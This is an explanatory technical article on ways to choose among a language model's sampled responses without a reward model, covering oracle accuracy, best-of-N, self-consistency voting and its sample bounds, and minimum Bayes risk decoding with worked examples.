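# Choosing among sampled responses without an external reward model

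## Sampling many responses and keeping one

Response selection means choosing one of several outputs a language model has produced for the same prompt. A model that fails a question on its first attempt will often succeed on its fifth or fiftieth, so a developer can use more computation to get better answers without retraining the model. The developer then needs a way to choose which response the user sees. The usual choice is a reward model, a second neural network trained to score responses. Developers can also select a response without one by counting how often each answer occurs, comparing the responses with one another, prompting the model to judge its own work, or measuring something in the model's internal computation.

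### Drawing the samples

A language model generates text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step the network computes a number, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities. The software then draws the next token at random according to those probabilities. Developers control the randomness through a setting called temperature, written T, which divides every logit before the softmax. If zⱼ is the logit of token j, its probability is

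p(j) = exp(zⱼ/T) / Σₖ exp(zₖ/T)

Suppose a model is choosing between two tokens with logits 2 and 1. The first has a probability of 73% at temperature T = 1, 88% at T = 0.5 and 62% at T = 2. Lowering the temperature therefore favours the more likely token, and raising it makes the probabilities more equal. At T = 0, the model always takes the token with the largest logit (Wu, Mirhoseini and Tambe, 2025, *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling*), so repeated attempts give the same text and there is nothing to choose among.

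Raising the sampling temperature makes responses more varied but also causes more mistakes. Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz (2026) measured this trade-off in *One Temperature to Rule Them All?*, typically drawing 1,500 responses per question at each of 16 to 38 temperatures, for four models. A model's chance of solving a question nearly always has a single peak as temperature varies. On some questions the model is right at T = 0, and raising the temperature only lowers its chance of being right. On others it is wrong at T = 0, sometimes right at moderate temperatures, and wrong again once the text degenerates, so it can reach a correct answer only by sampling.

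The best temperature differs from question to question. Wu and colleagues counted a question as solved if at least one response was correct, and found that small Qwen3 models solved 7.3 percentage points more questions on average when the samples were spread over many temperatures than when they all used one. Orly and colleagues found that tuning a single temperature to the number of samples can recover much of the benefit of mixing temperatures, which may be why most experiments use only one. Values between 0.6 and 0.8 are common. Kang, Zhao and Song (2025) drew 64 responses per question at 0.6 in *Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty*.

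The N responses drawn for one prompt make up a sample pool, and a selector is any rule that picks one response from the pool. Zhou, Xiong and Tan (2026), in *TRACE*, write the selector as a function that takes the question and the completed attempts and returns the index of one attempt. Such a selector cannot repair a response or combine two. Some systems do this by having another language model write a new answer from the whole pool, but the extra generation takes time and can introduce errors that no sample contained.

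### The ceiling on selection

No selector can return a correct response from a pool that has none. Oracle accuracy is the share of prompts whose sample pool holds at least one correct response, and it is the score that a perfect selector would get. Papers also call it coverage or pass@k, with k for the size of the pool. If each sample is correct with probability p, independently of the others, a pool of N contains a correct one with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. A model that is right only 5% of the time would then put a correct response into 96% of its pools of 64. In practice researchers draw a large number n of responses to a question, count the m correct ones, and compute the chance that a random subset of size k includes at least one of them:

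pass@k = 1 − C(n − m, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items out of a. Averaging over questions gives the oracle accuracy for pools of size k.

Oracle accuracy can become very high with enough samples. In *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024), a small open model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, reached 82.9% on competition mathematics problems with 100 samples and 98.44% with 10,000. When a program can check the work, a developer can get nearly all of this gain. Brown and colleagues also tested another model on real software issues from GitHub, which come with test suites, and the share it fixed rose from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250. Their mathematics problems had no such checker, and accuracy with voting or reward-model selection stayed near 41% however many samples were available.

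A selector's accuracy is the product of the oracle accuracy, which is the share of pools containing at least one correct response, and the share of those pools from which the selector picks a correct response. Sampling more responses raises the oracle accuracy but may leave the second share unchanged or lower it, because correct responses that turn up late are usually greatly outnumbered by wrong ones.

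How much a selector can improve accuracy depends on the task and the model. *Oracle Gap and Signal Fidelity* (2026) describes an experiment on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, with a pool of five samples per question. In 87.5% of the pools, all five samples gave the same letter, and a perfect selector would have beaten the first sample by about three points. With a weaker model from the same family, the margin was under one point. When the possible gain is this small, even a good selector can lower accuracy, because its mistaken switches away from correct first answers can outnumber its corrections.

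Oracle accuracy can also overstate a model's ability. With four options per question, blind guessing puts the right letter into 90% of pools of eight. Wu and colleagues found the same problem on competition questions whose answers are whole numbers. Going from 1,024 to 13,312 samples produced correct final answers to some further questions, but GPT-5 reviewed the reasoning and found it invalid, and they attributed the extra successes to lucky guesses. High oracle accuracy on a test with few possible answers is therefore weak evidence that the pool contains a sound solution.

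The lower bound is random choice, whose expected accuracy is that of a single sample. Experiments on selection often report both bounds, as *Intrinsic Selection and Particle Resampling for Inference-Time Scaling Beyond Domain Verifiability* (2026) does. A selector that falls below the lower bound is less accurate than drawing one sample.

### Reward models and best-of-N

A reward model is a separately trained network that gives a response a score meant to track human preference or correctness. Many papers call it a verifier when correctness is the target. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, survey the ways of training one. With responses that carry a right-or-wrong label, the developer trains the network to predict the label. With pairs of responses of which an annotator preferred one, the usual loss for a pair is

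−log σ(R(x, y⁺) − R(x, y⁻))

where R is the score, x the prompt, y⁺ the preferred response, y⁻ the rejected one, and σ the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss shrinks as the preferred response pulls ahead of the other. Only the difference between the two scores enters, so a score on its own means little, which is no obstacle to selection: a selector only has to rank responses to the same prompt.

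A process reward model scores each reasoning step, not only the finished response, so it can locate where a solution goes wrong. But it needs labels for individual steps, from human annotators or an automated procedure, and someone has to define what counts as a step. To rank whole responses, the developer must also combine the step scores into one number, often by taking the lowest.

In best-of-N, the simplest use of a reward model, the developer samples N responses and returns the one with the highest score. Some authors use the name for selection by any score, but here the score comes from a reward model unless the text says otherwise. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) gave an early demonstration with models from the GPT-3 family in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*. They fine-tuned a model on grade-school mathematics problems, sampled 100 solutions to each training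 problem, and labelled each solution by whether its final answer was correct. They then trained a second network to predict these labels. At test time they sampled 100 solutions to each new problem and returned the one this network scored highest, which improved performance about as much as making the original model 30 times larger.

When Cobbe and colleagues let the verifier choose from still larger pools, accuracy rose up to about 400 solutions and then began to fall. They suggested that a wide enough search finds wrong solutions that the verifier scores highly. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, named this effect overoptimization, which means selecting so hard on an imperfect score that true quality falls while the score rises. The decline starts later when the reward model is trained on more preference data, but Aouad, El Gadarri and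 Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, estimate that the attainable gain grows only with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

Exploitable errors are one reason to look for selectors that need no reward model. Another is computation, since Kang and colleagues note that a reward model often needs as many parameters as the language model it scores and has to be run on every response in the pool. Liu and colleagues report that reward models can also become less accurate when the subject, the difficulty or even the format of the reasoning differs from the training data. *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026) gives an example from outside mathematics, in which four general-purpose reward models picked among as many as 64 drafts of personalised writing. On the short-form datasets (news, scholarly text and tweets), the quality of the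 chosen draft, measured by word overlap with a reference text, mostly stayed flat or fell as the pool grew. Only one reward model produced any gain there, and it was tiny. Returning the first draft would have worked about as well on those tasks, and sometimes better.

### What the alternatives use instead

The selectors that replace a reward model differ most in what information they use from the pool of sampled responses. Each also relies on something else, listed in the last column of the table.

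| What the selector uses | Main methods | Outside help that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Final answers | Self-consistency: return the answer that occurs most often | A rule for extracting answers and deciding when two of them match |
| Whole texts | Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding: return the response with the highest average similarity to the other samples | A measure of similarity, called the utility function |
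| The model's own verdicts | Universal self-consistency (USC): show the model all its samples and ask for the most consistent one; self-evaluation: prompt it to grade or compare them | A judging prompt and further model calls; sometimes a different model as judge |
| Token probabilities | Self-certainty: score how far the next-token distributions lie from uniform, averaged over the response | Access to the probabilities, which some commercial services withhold |
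| Hidden states | Hidden-state probe: a small classifier that predicts correctness from the model's internal activations | Access to the activations, and responses labelled right or wrong |

The methods in the first two rows are closely related. Fernandez Astudillo, Sultan and colleagues (2025) show in *Optimal Policy Minimum Bayesian Risk* that MBR decoding becomes voting if the utility function gives 1 to a pair of responses with the same final answer and 0 to any other pair. A utility function that gives partial scores for similarity extends the idea to summaries, translations and other texts that almost never match exactly. Other selectors combine methods from two rows. For example, one kind of weighted voting, which *Boosting Self-Consistency with Ranking* (2026) uses as a baseline, multiplies each vote by the model's confidence in that response.

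Selection methods avoid reward models to different degrees. Some utility functions, such as ROUGE, are fixed formulas that count shared words. But COMET, a common choice for machine translation, is a neural network trained on human ratings of translations, so a selector built on it relies on much the same kind of learned judgement as a reward model does. The distinction is also unclear when a language model judges the samples. Liu and colleagues count a language model that writes a critique and derives a score from it as a "generative" reward model, so asking a stronger model to judge the pool arguably brings back the component the developer set out to avoid. Asking the model that wrote the samples to judge them at least adds no second network.

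Probes need the most supervision. In *SCATR*, Shyamal, Ekbote and colleagues (2026) typically take a few hundred problems, sample responses to each, label the responses by running tests or checking answers, and train a small network on the model's activations at the last token of each response. This network functions as a reward model, but it is hundreds of times smaller than the process reward model they compared it with, and it works only for the language model whose activations they trained it on. Other methods use hidden states without labels. One of them computes the stable rank of the activations, which measures how evenly they spread over different directions, and treats a higher value as a sign of a better response.

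This group of methods does not use a reward model when selecting a response, but one may already have influenced the token probabilities. Developers have widely used reward models to fine-tune chat models on human preferences, and that training changes the probabilities used to calculate self-certainty.

### An example pool

A small case makes the differences concrete. Take a mathematics question whose correct answer is 64, and a pool of eight samples:

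| Final answer | Samples |
|---|---|
| 50 | 4 |
| 64 (correct) | 3 |
| 12 | 1 |

Oracle selection succeeds because the pool contains a correct response. Random choice succeeds three times in eight. Plain voting fails because 50 beats the correct answer, 64, by four votes to three. A selector that scores each response separately succeeds if any of the three correct samples gets the highest score, however many wrong ones there are. Weighted voting falls between these last two methods, and it succeeds here only if the samples with the answer 64 have, on average, more than a third more weight than those with the answer 50.

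A pool of responses often contains a correct answer that isn't the most common one. In *When More Sampling Hurts*, Bay and Yearick (2026) analysed 256 responses from a small Llama model to each of 500 competition problems. The pool contained a correct answer for 88% of the problems, but the most common answer was correct for only 45%.

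## Voting on the final answer

Self-consistency selects the most frequent final answer among the sampled responses. It relies on correct solutions to a problem ending in the same answer, while mistaken ones tend to end in different answers. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) introduced the method, and researchers now routinely compare other selectors with it. Many papers call it majority voting, although the winning answer only needs more votes than any other, which may be well under half.

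### How the vote works

The developer prompts the model to write out its reasoning before it answers, a technique called chain-of-thought prompting, and draws N responses at a temperature above zero. A program then extracts the final answer from each response, converts the answers to a standard form so that equal ones match, and counts them. If aᵢ is the answer extracted from response i, the winner is

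â = arg maxₐ Σᵢ 1[aᵢ = a]

where 1[aᵢ = a] equals 1 if response i gave the answer a, and 0 otherwise.

One problem in the original experiments is to find the distance between two stops on a 60-mile bicycle trip, the first after 20 miles and the second 15 miles before the end. At temperature zero, Google's PaLM model subtracted 20 from 60 and answered 40. Two sampled responses gave the correct answer, 25. One subtracted both 20 and 15 from 60, while the other placed the second stop at mile 45 and subtracted 20. Both responses count as votes for 25, even though their reasoning differs.

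Extraction needs a rule for each type of task. For arithmetic, Wang and colleagues took the first number after "The answer is", because the worked examples in their prompt led the model to finish that way. Mehta (2026), in *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?*, tried several patterns in turn and used the last number in the response if none matched. The standard form also depends on the task. In *Reasoning with Continuous Latent Diffusion* (2026), simple numerical clean-up is enough to group answers to grade-school problems, but harder mathematics needs Math-Verify, a program that checks whether two expressions are equivalent. Responses with no usable answer are excluded from the vote, and ties are broken at random. Two answers either agree or tie, so voting needs at least three samples to beat a single draw.

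The program returns any member of the winning group, since the vote doesn't rank responses that share an answer. A response with the right answer may still contain bad reasoning. Wang and colleagues found false population figures in sampled responses that correctly answered a question about cities.

### The original results

Wang and colleagues tested voting on language models with 20 billion to 540 billion parameters. They drew 40 responses per question, averaged the results over ten runs, and compared them with the results from a single response at temperature zero. The table gives accuracy with and without voting on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, and StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that take several steps of everyday reasoning.

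| Model | GSM8K | StrategyQA |
|---|---|---|
| UL2 (20 billion parameters) | 4.1% → 7.3% | 53.3% → 54.9% |
| LaMDA (137 billion) | 17.1% → 27.7% | 65.4% → 67.8% |
| GPT-3, code-davinci-001 | 14.6% → 23.4% | 56.7% → 61.7% |
| GPT-3, code-davinci-002 | 60.1% → 78.0% | 73.4% → 79.8% |
| PaLM (540 billion) | 56.5% → 74.4% | 75.3% → 81.6% |

The best earlier result on GSM8K was 55%, from a fine-tuned GPT-3 model with a trained verifier of the kind Cobbe and colleagues had introduced. Voting beat this by a wide margin and needed no training. But PaLM already scored 56.5% without voting, so the comparison doesn't show that voting selects better than a verifier would from the same pool of responses.

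Returning the sampled response with the highest probability improved accuracy much less than voting did. Weighting each vote by the response's probability made almost no difference once the probabilities were adjusted for length. Wang and colleagues also reordered the examples in the prompt 40 times, took LaMDA's temperature-zero answer each time, and held a vote over those answers. This raised accuracy on GSM8K from 17.1% to only 19.2%, compared with 27.7% for voting over 40 sampled responses. The variety that makes voting work therefore came mainly from sampling different lines of reasoning. Most of the gain came from the first few samples, and Wang and colleagues suggested starting with five or ten.

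### How many samples a vote needs

The number of samples that a vote needs depends on how far the correct answer leads its strongest rival. Huang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Sample Complexity and Representation Ability of Test-time Scaling Paradigms*, define p(o) as the probability that the model ends with answer o, added up over every line of reasoning that leads there. If o* is the correct answer, the gap is

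Δ = p(o*) − max p(o), taken over all o ≠ o*

Suppose a model gives the correct answer 40% of the time and three wrong answers 30%, 20% and 10% of the time, so Δ = 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1. The model is wrong more often than right, but a vote over enough samples will almost always pick the correct answer, because it only has to beat each wrong answer separately, as *Slim-SC* (2025) points out.

Let δ be the chance of failure that the developer will accept. Huang and colleagues prove that when Δ is positive, the following numbers of samples are enough:

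- voting: N ≥ 2 ln(1/δ) / Δ²
- best-of-N: N ≥ 2 ln(1/δ) / Δ

With Δ = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, ln(1/δ) is about 3, so the bounds are about 600 samples for voting and 60 for best-of-N. If the gap Δ shrinks to 0.05, the bounds rise to about 2,400 and 120.

The square in 1/Δ² comes from random variation in the counts. After N samples, the correct answer leads its rival by NΔ votes on average, but chance typically shifts that lead by an amount proportional to √N. The expected lead exceeds this variation only when N is larger than about 1/Δ². Best-of-N needs only one correct response in the pool. Each sample is correct with probability at least Δ, so the chance that none is correct is at most (1 − Δ)ᴺ, which becomes small once N is a few times 1/Δ. Huang and colleagues also construct cases in which 1/Δ² samples for voting, or 1/Δ for best-of-N, still leave a fixed chance of failure, so nobody can improve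 the order of either bound in general.

The bounds are guarantees and can be far from the number of samples a particular question needs. If a model gives the correct answer 55% of the time and a single wrong answer 45% of the time, a vote needs roughly 270 samples to be right 95% of the time, while a selector that always recognises the correct answer needs four samples. The voting bound can also be too low, because its proof uses an inequality that leaves out the number of possible answers. The 600 samples it gives are enough when there is only one wrong answer. For K wrong answers, a standard correction replaces ln(1/δ) with ln(K/δ), which gives about 1,060 samples when K is ten.

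The comparison depends heavily on the assumption that the reward function has its maximum at the correct answer and nowhere else. Under this assumption, best-of-N succeeds whenever the pool contains a correct response, so the 1/Δ rate is the rate for an oracle. Huang and colleagues justify the assumption by noting that p itself is such a function when Δ is positive. But a developer who has one response doesn't know the total probability of its answer, and would have to estimate it by sampling many responses and counting, which is what voting does. A trained reward model makes errors that the theorem leaves out, so the theorem doesn't show whether a real reward model will beat a vote.

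### Why accuracy levels off

Voting fails when Δ is zero or negative. When Δ is zero, the correct answer and a wrong one are equally probable, so more samples don't help voting choose between them. When Δ is negative, a wrong answer is the most probable, and a larger pool makes it more likely to win. *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling* (2026) calls voting a "mode amplifier", where the mode is the most probable answer. As the pool grows, the chance of error falls exponentially on questions where the correct answer is the mode, and the chance of success falls exponentially on questions where a wrong answer is the mode.

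The example pool from the previous section shows the effect. Suppose its proportions match the model's true probabilities, so that each sample gives 50 with probability 1/2, the correct answer 64 with probability 3/8, and 12 with probability 1/8. A vote among 100 samples is then right only about 9% of the time, and a vote among 400 less than 1%. Yet just eight samples have a 98% chance of including a correct response.

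As the number of samples grows, the accuracy of voting on a benchmark approaches the share of questions for which the model's most probable answer is correct. This explains why voting levelled off near 41% in the experiments of Brown and colleagues. Oracle accuracy keeps rising because the model will eventually produce a correct response to any question it has even a small chance of answering correctly. Voting accuracy can also peak and then fall. This happens if voting gets the easy questions right after a few samples, but with more samples gets more questions wrong where a wrong answer is slightly more probable than the correct one.

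*When Does Reasoning Help Entity Disambiguation?* (2026) measures the loss by subtracting Maj@k, the expected accuracy of a vote among k responses, from pass@k, the oracle accuracy. The two are equal at k = 1. In *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, Ma and Zhang (2026) measured both quantities for three open reasoning models on 150 problems from recent mathematics contests. With 16 responses per problem, voting accuracy was 78.4% and oracle accuracy was 87.7%. When the vote was wrong, the correct answer was among the responses only 43% of the time, so no selector could have chosen correctly in the other 57% of cases.

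Ma and Zhang then drew eight more responses from the same model and replaced the original answer only if enough of them agreed on a different one. Few answers changed when five or six had to agree, and none changed when seven or eight had to. Where the original vote was wrong, the new responses usually did not agree with one another, so sampling the same model again rarely gave strong evidence against its original answer.

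The exponential rates apply to one question at a time. *Optimal Self-Consistency for Efficient Reasoning with Large Language Models* finds that error over a dataset declines more slowly, following a power law. A mixture of questions can produce this pattern because some have gaps so close to zero that even hundreds of samples don't settle them. The same paper proves that a limited sample budget reduces error more if the developer allocates more of it to difficult questions. However, the extra samples help only where the correct answer has a narrow lead, and the developer can't tell which questions those are.

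Stopping early on easy questions is a simpler way to reduce the number of samples. *Breaking the Pre-Sampling Barrier* (Yoon, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) compares several ways to do this on small models, with a limit of 40 samples. One existing method draws responses one by one and stops when more than 95% of them agree. With the model Gemma3-4B on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, it used 10.6 samples on average and matched the full vote's accuracy of 67.6%. The paper's own method predicts difficulty from the model's internal activations before any sampling, and gives a single response to questions it predicts are easy. It used 5.2 samples on average and scored 70.0%. On a harder contest set, the existing method still needed 27 samples because the answers took longer to converge.

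### Gains on stronger models

In 2022, voting helped large models more than small ones. Newer models start from much higher accuracy on the same kinds of test, which limits what voting can add. A model that is right 98% of the time, for example, can gain at most two percentage points. If p is the chance that a single sample answers a given question correctly, voting over very many samples raises expected accuracy on that question by 1 − p when the correct answer is the most likely one, and lowers it by p when a wrong answer is.

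Loo (2025), in *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge*, reports small gains from voting with Google's Gemini 2.5 models. On MATH-500, Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 98% with one response to 99.6% with 15, using about 15 times as many tokens. On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several documents, the smaller Flash-Lite model gained 0.4 points with 20 samples. Flash-Lite's accuracy on MATH-500 peaked at about ten samples and fell slightly after 15. Loo concludes that developers should reserve voting for problems that a model can't reliably solve in one attempt.

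The conclusion is reasonable, but the experiment is weak evidence about voting itself. A second model read the responses and chose the most consistent answer rather than counting votes, so that model's mistakes could have caused the decline. Loo also tested Flash-Lite on only 250 questions, where 0.4 points is a single question. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the error rate fell from 2% to 0.4%, which eliminated four-fifths of the remaining errors, but at a price few users would pay.

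In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) counted actual votes for eight open models, half of them reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before answering. On MATH-500, voting over eight samples instead of using one raised accuracy by 1.1 points for the reasoning models and 3.5 points for the others. The reasoning models had started closer to 100%, and voting eliminated about 25% of the errors in both groups. On four other benchmarks, which were mostly harder, voting eliminated about 16% of the reasoning models' errors and 9% of the others'. The reasoning models therefore gained fewer points on MATH-500 because the test was easy for them, and voting can still help them on harder questions.

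Two Qwen3 models in this experiment can run with reasoning on or off. Averaged over model sizes and benchmarks, turning it on cut the share of questions with fewer than half the samples correct from 36.9% to 13.6%, which leaves fewer questions for a vote to decide. Reasoning also made the remaining wrong answers more likely to match each other, so voting is less likely to pick the correct answer on those questions.

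Results for commercial models from late 2025 are mixed. Mehta tested four of them on 100 GSM8K problems. Voting over five samples raised GPT-5.2 from 78% to 90% and Gemini 3 Flash from 81% to 86%, but lowered Claude Opus 4.5 from 78% to 74.3%. The starting scores are surprisingly low, given that GPT-3 reached 78% with voting in 2022. Mehta capped responses at 1,024 tokens, and when the program found no marked answer, it took the last number in the text. Some of the apparent errors may therefore be unfinished solutions from which the program took an intermediate figure, so the results may have little to do with reasoning.

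Voting is also unreliable for very weak models. In *When Self-Consistency Hurts*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested two models of about a billion parameters or fewer, in full and compressed versions, with five samples per problem. Voting changed accuracy by −3 to +7 points compared with the response at temperature zero. In the worst case, a compressed Qwen model on MATH-500, voting corrected wrong answers on 4% of problems and spoiled correct answers on 7%. The full version of that model gave an average of 3.8 different answers in five samples, so two matching responses were often enough to win. Across all the models, 80% to 90% of the spoiled answers lost to an answer with at most two votes. Five samples are too few to show whether the correct answer would have won with more. Each comparison also used only 200 problems, so the three-point loss is a difference of six problems.

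### Answers that can be matched

All of these experiments use questions with short answers that a program can compare. Comparison is easiest when the prompt supplies the options, as in a multiple-choice test. Voting also works outside mathematics if the developer can turn the task into a choice. In entity disambiguation, for example, the model decides which person, place or thing a name refers to, and it can answer with a number from a shortlist.

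Failing to match equivalent answers can change the winner. Suppose four of eight responses give the correct answer, one half, and three agree on a wrong one. If two of the correct responses use 1/2 and two use 0.5, a program that treats these as different answers will pick the wrong answer by three votes to two. Errors in extracting answers also add false candidates. Althoubi found that one model appeared to give 20 different answers on a test with four options, until the analysis excluded responses the program could not match to an option.

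Voting may not help with longer outputs, such as summaries, proofs and programs, because if all eight texts in a pool are different, each gets one vote and the method amounts to random choice. Wang and colleagues noted that voting requires a fixed set of possible answers, and suggested that developers could extend it to free text with a good measure of whether two responses agree or contradict each other.

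## Choosing the response most similar to the rest

Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding returns the response with the highest average similarity to the other samples. It counts partial agreement, so it can handle the summaries, translations and programs for which voting amounts to random choice. The response it selects depends strongly on the utility function, the developer's measure of similarity.

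### The formula

The method comes from decision theory, where the best choice under uncertainty is the one with the highest expected utility. Let x be the prompt, y a candidate response, and r a reference, meaning a good answer to compare it with. The ideal choice is

ŷ = arg max over y of E[u(y, r)], with r drawn from p(r | x)

where u(y, r) is the utility. "Risk" is the statistical term for expected loss, and a loss is a utility with its sign reversed, so the response with the highest expected utility has the lowest risk.

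Ideally, p would describe the answers that skilled people would write. Nobody has that distribution, so developers substitute the language model's own, as Freitag, Grangier and colleagues explain in *High Quality Rather than High Model Probability* (2022). Averaging over every possible text is also impossible, so they average over the N responses in the sample pool:

ŷ = arg max over yᵢ of (1/N) Σⱼ u(yᵢ, yⱼ)

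Each sample is both a candidate and a substitute reference for scoring the other candidates. A text that the model produces twice counts twice, so probable texts influence the average similarity more without explicit weighting. The method works only to the extent that the model's typical output resembles a good answer.

Comparing every candidate with every other sample takes N(N − 1) comparisons, or 4,032 for 64 samples. Some utility functions give the same score in either order, which halves the number of comparisons. Others, including the BLEU score common in translation research, depend on which text is used as the reference, as Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) point out in *Noisy-Channel Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*.

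The candidates and references can also be separate samples, since references should represent everything the model might write but candidates only need to be good. Bertsch, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *It's MBR All the Way Down*, summarised news articles with 30 references sampled at T = 1 and 30 candidates sampled at T = 0.5, using BEER, a similarity measure designed for translation, as the utility function. The chosen summaries scored 46.3 for word overlap with human-written ones, against 44.0 for the model's temperature-zero output and 43.2 for beam search, a standard procedure that looks for a highly probable text. Earlier researchers had used the same model, articles and utility function, but their candidates were the references plus some other outputs, and MBR decoding did worse than beam search.

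### An example with four replies

Suppose a model writes four replies to a prompt, and the utility function gives these similarities:

| Reply | A | B | C | D | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.57 |
| B | 0.8 | – | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.53 |
| C | 0.7 | 0.6 | – | 0.1 | 0.47 |
| D | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | – | 0.17 |

MBR decoding returns A, whereas a vote would end in a four-way tie. D ranks last regardless of its quality because the calculation doesn't measure whether a reply is true or useful. If A, B and C all repeat a common misconception and D corrects it, MBR decoding still returns A.

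D's position improves only if the model writes more replies like it. Suppose new samples have a similarity of 0.9 to D and to each other, and 0.2 to A, B and C. With one such reply, A still wins. With two, the pool has three replies of each kind, and one of the new ones wins with an average similarity of 0.48 against 0.42 for A, because the replies in D's group resemble one another more closely. The result of MBR decoding therefore depends on how closely replies agree as well as how many there are, while the result of a vote depends only on the number.

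### From speech recognition to self-consistency

Speech researchers adopted the method in the 1990s. A speech recogniser normally returned the most probable sentence. In *Explicit Word Error Minimization in N-best List Rescoring* (1997), Stolcke, Konig and Weintraub showed that this sentence doesn't necessarily have the fewest wrong words, and instead chose the one with the lowest expected number of word errors. In *Minimum Bayes-Risk Decoding for Statistical Machine Translation* (2004), Kumar and Byrne applied the idea to lists of 1,000 candidate English translations of each Chinese sentence. They called the result a consensus translation, the one closest on average to all the likely translations.

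Probability can be a poor guide to quality in translation. Freitag and colleagues give the example of a German sentence saying that an outbreak had come "mit Ansage", an idiom meaning that people could see it coming. The model assigned a far higher probability to the literal translation produced by beam search, "The outbreak came 'with announcement'", than to a human translator's "The outbreak occurred 'predictably'".

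If the utility is 1 for identical texts and 0 otherwise, MBR decoding returns the most probable text. Kumar and Byrne call this criterion very harsh, because a nearly perfect translation gets the same score as a useless one. If only the final answers have to match, MBR decoding becomes self-consistency, because a response's average utility is then the share of the pool with its answer. Bertsch and colleagues use this equivalence to explain why self-consistency works better with random samples than with beam search outputs. Random samples, unlike beam search, give an unbiased estimate of each answer's probability.

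### Utility functions

Developers have used many measures of similarity, which differ in how much they learned from human judgements.

| Utility function | How it compares two texts | Training data |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU, ROUGE, chrF | Counts the words, word sequences or character sequences they share | None |
| BERTScore, YiSi | Matches the words of one text with the words of the other that are closest in meaning, using a language model's vectors | General text |
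| Sentence embeddings | Turns each text into one vector and measures the angle between the two | Text passages to tell apart or match |
| BLEURT, COMET | Predicts the score a person would give one text, with the other as reference | Human ratings of translations |
| Judge model | Reads the prompt and both texts, and writes a score | General text, often with graded responses |

A developer can also compare two programs by running them on the same inputs and checking whether they give the same outputs. Programs with entirely different code can match this way.

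Word overlap takes little compute and is easy to interpret, but it misses paraphrases. Comparing vectors can detect paraphrases, but a single vector for a whole text may obscure a small, important difference, such as a changed number. BLEURT and COMET track human ratings of translations more closely than word overlap does, though both make errors.

MBR decoding tends to raise whichever score it uses as its utility function, so automatic scores can't show which utility function is best. In *Overfitting Mitigation via Singular Value Decomposition in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, Soetedjo, Sakai and colleagues (2026) compared five utility functions on English-to-German translation, with 256 samples per sentence. Each score rose most when it was the utility function. Selecting by COMET, for example, raised the COMET score by 8.0 points over output without MBR decoding but lowered BLEU by 0.5.

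Freitag and colleagues hired professional translators to mark errors in translations from English into German. Each major error counted 5 points and most minor ones 1, so lower scores are better. Beam search averaged 2.03. Choosing among 1,000 samples gave 1.86 with BLEU, 2.14 with chrF, 2.45 with YiSi, and 1.57 and 1.66 with two versions of BLEURT. Only the BLEURT results were significantly better than beam search, and BLEURT's choices shared fewer words with the reference translation than beam search's did. In this experiment, the measures not trained on human ratings gave little or no benefit.

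That result weakens the case for MBR decoding as a replacement for a reward model, since BLEURT, like COMET, is nearly a reward model itself. The main difference is that BLEURT scores a response against another text, which can help. In *Better Instruction-Following Through Minimum Bayes Risk* (Wu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024), a judge model fine-tuned for grading picked better chat responses by comparing samples than by scoring each one alone.

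A developer who accepts a trained evaluator may not need to compare responses with each other. Heineman, Dou and Xu (2024), in *Improving Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding with Multi-Prompt*, also tried scoring each translation once with a trained metric that needs no reference. This takes N evaluations for N translations instead of roughly N², and it outperformed MBR decoding. But on programming problems, comparing what the programs did when run worked better than scoring each program alone.

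Using fewer references also reduces computation. When Soetedjo and colleagues compared each of 256 candidates with only four references, selecting by COMET still raised the COMET score by 7.2 points, nearly as much as the 8.0 points with all 256. Selecting by BLEU needed more references, lowering the BLEU score by 1.7 points with four and raising it by 0.9 with 256. A trained metric can apparently score a translation fairly well from a few comparisons, while a metric based on word overlap needs many references to average out chance differences in wording.

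### ModeX

Choi and Li (2026), in *ModeX*, propose a selector for open-ended text that uses no trained evaluator. It looks for the largest group of similar responses and returns the most central one, in three steps:

1. **Build a similarity graph.** For each pair of responses, the program compares their sets of single words, word pairs and word triples. For each kind of set, it divides the number of items the two responses share by the number that appear in either. The similarity Aᵢⱼ is the sum of the three ratios, so it runs from 0 to 3.
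2. **Split the pool.** The program gives each response a number fᵢ so as to minimise ½ Σ Aᵢⱼ(fᵢ − fⱼ)², which keeps the numbers of similar responses close together. The numbers must sum to zero and their squares to one, so they can't all be equal. Responses with negative numbers form one group and the rest form the other. The program then computes the conductance, which is the total similarity across the split divided by the total similarity of the less connected group's members to everything in the pool. If the conductance is below 0.8, the program keeps the larger group and tries to split it again.
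3. **Return the central response.** From the group that remains, the program returns the response with the highest total similarity to the others.

The third step is MBR decoding within the surviving group. Splitting the pool first can change the winner, because it favors a larger group over one whose members are more similar to each other. For example, suppose four responses have similarities of 0.5 to one another, three others have similarities of 0.9, and the similarity between the groups is 0.1. Plain MBR decoding picks from the group of three, whose members have an average similarity of 0.37 to the other responses, compared with 0.30 for the group of four. ModeX computes a conductance of 0.18, discards the group of three, and picks from the group of four, as a vote would.

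However, the threshold of 0.8 is lenient. If all 16 responses in a pool were equally similar, an even split would have a conductance of only 0.53, so the program could discard half of a pool that contains no separate groups.

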